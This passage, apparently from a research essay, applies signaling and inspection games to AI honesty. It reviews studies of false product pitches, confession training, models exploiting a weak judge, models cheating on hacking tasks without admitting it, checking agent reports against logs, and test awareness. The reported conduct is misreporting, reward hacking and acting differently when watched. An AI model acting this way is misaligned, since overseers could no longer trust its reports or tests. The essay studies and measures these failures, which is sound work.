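The experiment reproduces only the senders' half of a signaling game, because the customers never change. They don't see the product description and never find out that a pitch was false, so they don't grow more skeptical as the females in the mating game do. In theory, misstatements should keep increasing as long as they win customers, but the models went through the training texts only once, which is too brief to show where the increase would end. To look for a stable mixture of true and false pitches, researchers would need customers who learn from bad purchases.

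El and Zou found that real people, like the simulated audience, preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 paired comparisons (56%). This doesn't mean that misstatements won them over, since only 2.6% of those pitches contained any.

### Rewarding confessions

If a reward for looking successful encourages false reports, a separate reward for honesty might prevent them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a trial of this idea with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a request, the model is instructed to write a confession that lists what the answer should have done and admits where it fell short. In the signaling game, the state is whether the answer complied, and the receiver during training is a second model that scores the confession for honesty. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, and nothing in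 the confession can lower that reward.

This arrangement is meant to create a common interest in one channel while leaving the conflict in the other. It also preserves the model's incentive to do good work, because a good answer earns more reward than a bad one regardless of what the confession adds.

In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is apparently a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. If half the answers broke an instruction, it would be 8.8%. OpenAI reports that almost all these failures happened when the model was confused about the instructions or hadn't noticed its mistake. In those cases the model, as the sender, didn't know the state, so rewarding honesty could not have helped.

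The scoring model often can't verify a confession either, so it rewards confessions that look honest, and a convincing false one might score just as well. OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge to score both answers and confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge, so its answers scored higher even as they got worse. Its confessions still became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its violations.

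OpenAI's explanation is that a true account is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one. This kind of difference supports honest signaling, since a liar has to do more work for the same reward. The difference could shrink as models get better at inventing consistent stories. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and used relatively little data and computing power.

Signaling theory also gives a reason to expect less honest confessions if developers use them for other purposes, such as finding bad answers and training the model to avoid such answers. Confessing would then lead to a later change in the behavior that earned the model its main reward. Whether this would make confessions less honest depends on whether training could link a confession to that later change. OpenAI's trial did not test this because it kept the rewards for confessions and answers separate throughout.

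Another approach teaches admissions by example. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) builds 770 training conversations from 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. In each conversation, the model gives one of the answers, the user asks whether it was true, and the model replies honestly. This habit is meant to carry over to admitting hidden objectives. Because the model copies honest replies and isn't rewarded for them, the paper tests how habits generalize, not how a signaling game plays out. In a signaling model, such a habit would be the starting point, and later rewards would determine how long it lasted.

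Without special training, models' admissions are unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking tasks with rules about which systems and methods were allowed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat in some runs. When asked afterward, the models did not consistently acknowledge cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules. These figures and OpenAI's 4.4% come from different models, tasks and questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the benefit of confession training.

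### Checking reports against the record

An overseer can also compare the report with the agent's logs. Yang and colleagues built software that does this automatically. It caught 87% of unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of faithful ones. The same underlying model caught only 60% when they simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims.

In the inspection game, with a penalty of 4 for an exposed lie, an overseer that catches 60% of the lies it inspects would have to check about a third of "done" reports to deter lying, while one that catches 87% would have to check 23%. Checking also spares the overseer later work. When users in the recorded sessions challenged a false claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 further user turns and almost 13 minutes of the agent's working time, although half of the cases took less than six minutes.

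Both detection rates come from agents that had never trained against the software. If agents were rewarded for passing its checks, training would reinforce the false claims the software tended to miss, much as drongos switch to alarm calls that babblers have not just heard. The 87% rate would then apply only at the start of training, so the overseer would have to keep measuring it.

### Signals that agents develop themselves

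All these models begin with human language and words that users already trust. Experiments in which artificial agents develop their own signals remove that advantage. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), a sender and receiver play Lewis's game in separate environments, and the sender never learns which act the receiver chose. Both adjust their use of signals after each round. The experiment separately measures how often the pair succeeds and whether both interpret the signals the same way. Because the two always earn the same reward, the experiment offers a baseline for studies of conflict but does not test deception.

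*Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) introduces a conflict of interest between sender and receiver but fixes what the signals mean. The sender's reward depends on what the receiver does. The sender chooses a probability p and commits to revealing the receiver's best action with that probability. Both then learn, and the researchers ask whether each can find its best response to the other.

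The theory predicts a different outcome if the sender can commit to a rate of lying. In the mixed equilibrium of the inspection game, the agent lies about half of its failures and gains nothing, because inspections cancel the profit. If it could commit to lying about slightly fewer than half, the overseer would do best to accept every report without inspection. The agent would then collect almost 20 points per 100 tasks, while the overseer would stay close to zero. A released model with fixed weights is in a somewhat similar position, because its rate of false reports stays the same while users adjust to it, although training won't necessarily have set the rate at this profitable level.

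Neither experiment combines partly opposed interests with signals that start out meaningless. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, signals did start out meaningless, and when the sender's interests differed from the receiver's, the sender kept changing its code instead of settling on one. But the receiver always knew the sender's current policy, unlike users of AI agents.

### Tests that a model can recognize

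Tests may overstate a model's ordinary honesty if the model behaves more honestly when it suspects a test and is more often suspicious in tests than in real work. Its suspicion then helps it distinguish the two, like the cues that undermine random inspection. If the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, its suspicion gives it no useful cue, so even frequent suspicion doesn't by itself make test results misleading.

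Suspicion must also affect what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's own figures for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. In 43% of audit transcripts, an automated judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust the other test results.

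Højmark and colleagues faced the same problem. Some models that saw a grader's preference in their instructions treated it as a trap and chose what they thought an evaluator would want to see. This is one reason the researchers used training documents to change the model's expectations.

Test awareness weakens evidence of honesty more than evidence of dishonesty. Smyth and colleagues note that if models misreport more when they think nobody is watching, the rates in their benchmark are too low. The reports that Yang and colleagues studied came from developers' actual work, so there was no test to detect. To measure the effect directly, researchers could give agents two versions of the same jobs, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, then compare the reports with the logs.

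### Predictions that still need a test

The hybrid equilibrium's most distinctive prediction is that a moderately heavier penalty does not change the long-run rate of lying. Testing this requires an overseer that adapts, but the overseers and audiences in the experiments on work reports, promises, persuasion and confessions did not adapt.

The inspection game suggests a design with two groups of agents in training. In one group, the overseer learns from its inspections and adjusts how often it checks. In the other, it always inspects 15% of "done" reports. Each group would train once with a penalty of 4 for an exposed lie and once with a penalty of 9:

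| | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer adapts | Lies about half of failures; 20% of reports inspected | Lies about half of failures; 10% of reports inspected |
| Overseer always inspects 15% | Lies about all failures | Lies about none |

Researchers would have to average the rates of lying and inspection over a long stretch of training, since both may cycle. If the heavier penalty reduced lying in both groups, the hybrid equilibrium would be a poor model of these agents, perhaps because they learn too slowly or because honest habits from earlier training persist. If it reduced lying only in the second group, that would be good evidence for the theory.

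The game also predicts that agents that succeed more often will lie about a larger share of their failures. With the same payoffs as before, raising the success rate from 60% to 70% would raise the share of failed tasks that the agent reports as done from 50% to 78%.

Smyth and colleagues' results from 12 models are inconclusive on this point. Models that completed more reviews tended to make explicit false claims about a larger share of the reviews they didn't complete, with a correlation of about 0.5. If failing to mention the incomplete reviews also counts as misreporting, the correlation is about −0.4. Twelve models are too few to settle the question, and they differ in much more than their success rates. The prediction also assumes that users have learned how reliable each model is and trust it accordingly. A better test would give one model easier and harder versions of the same job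 and let readers find out afterward which reports were true.
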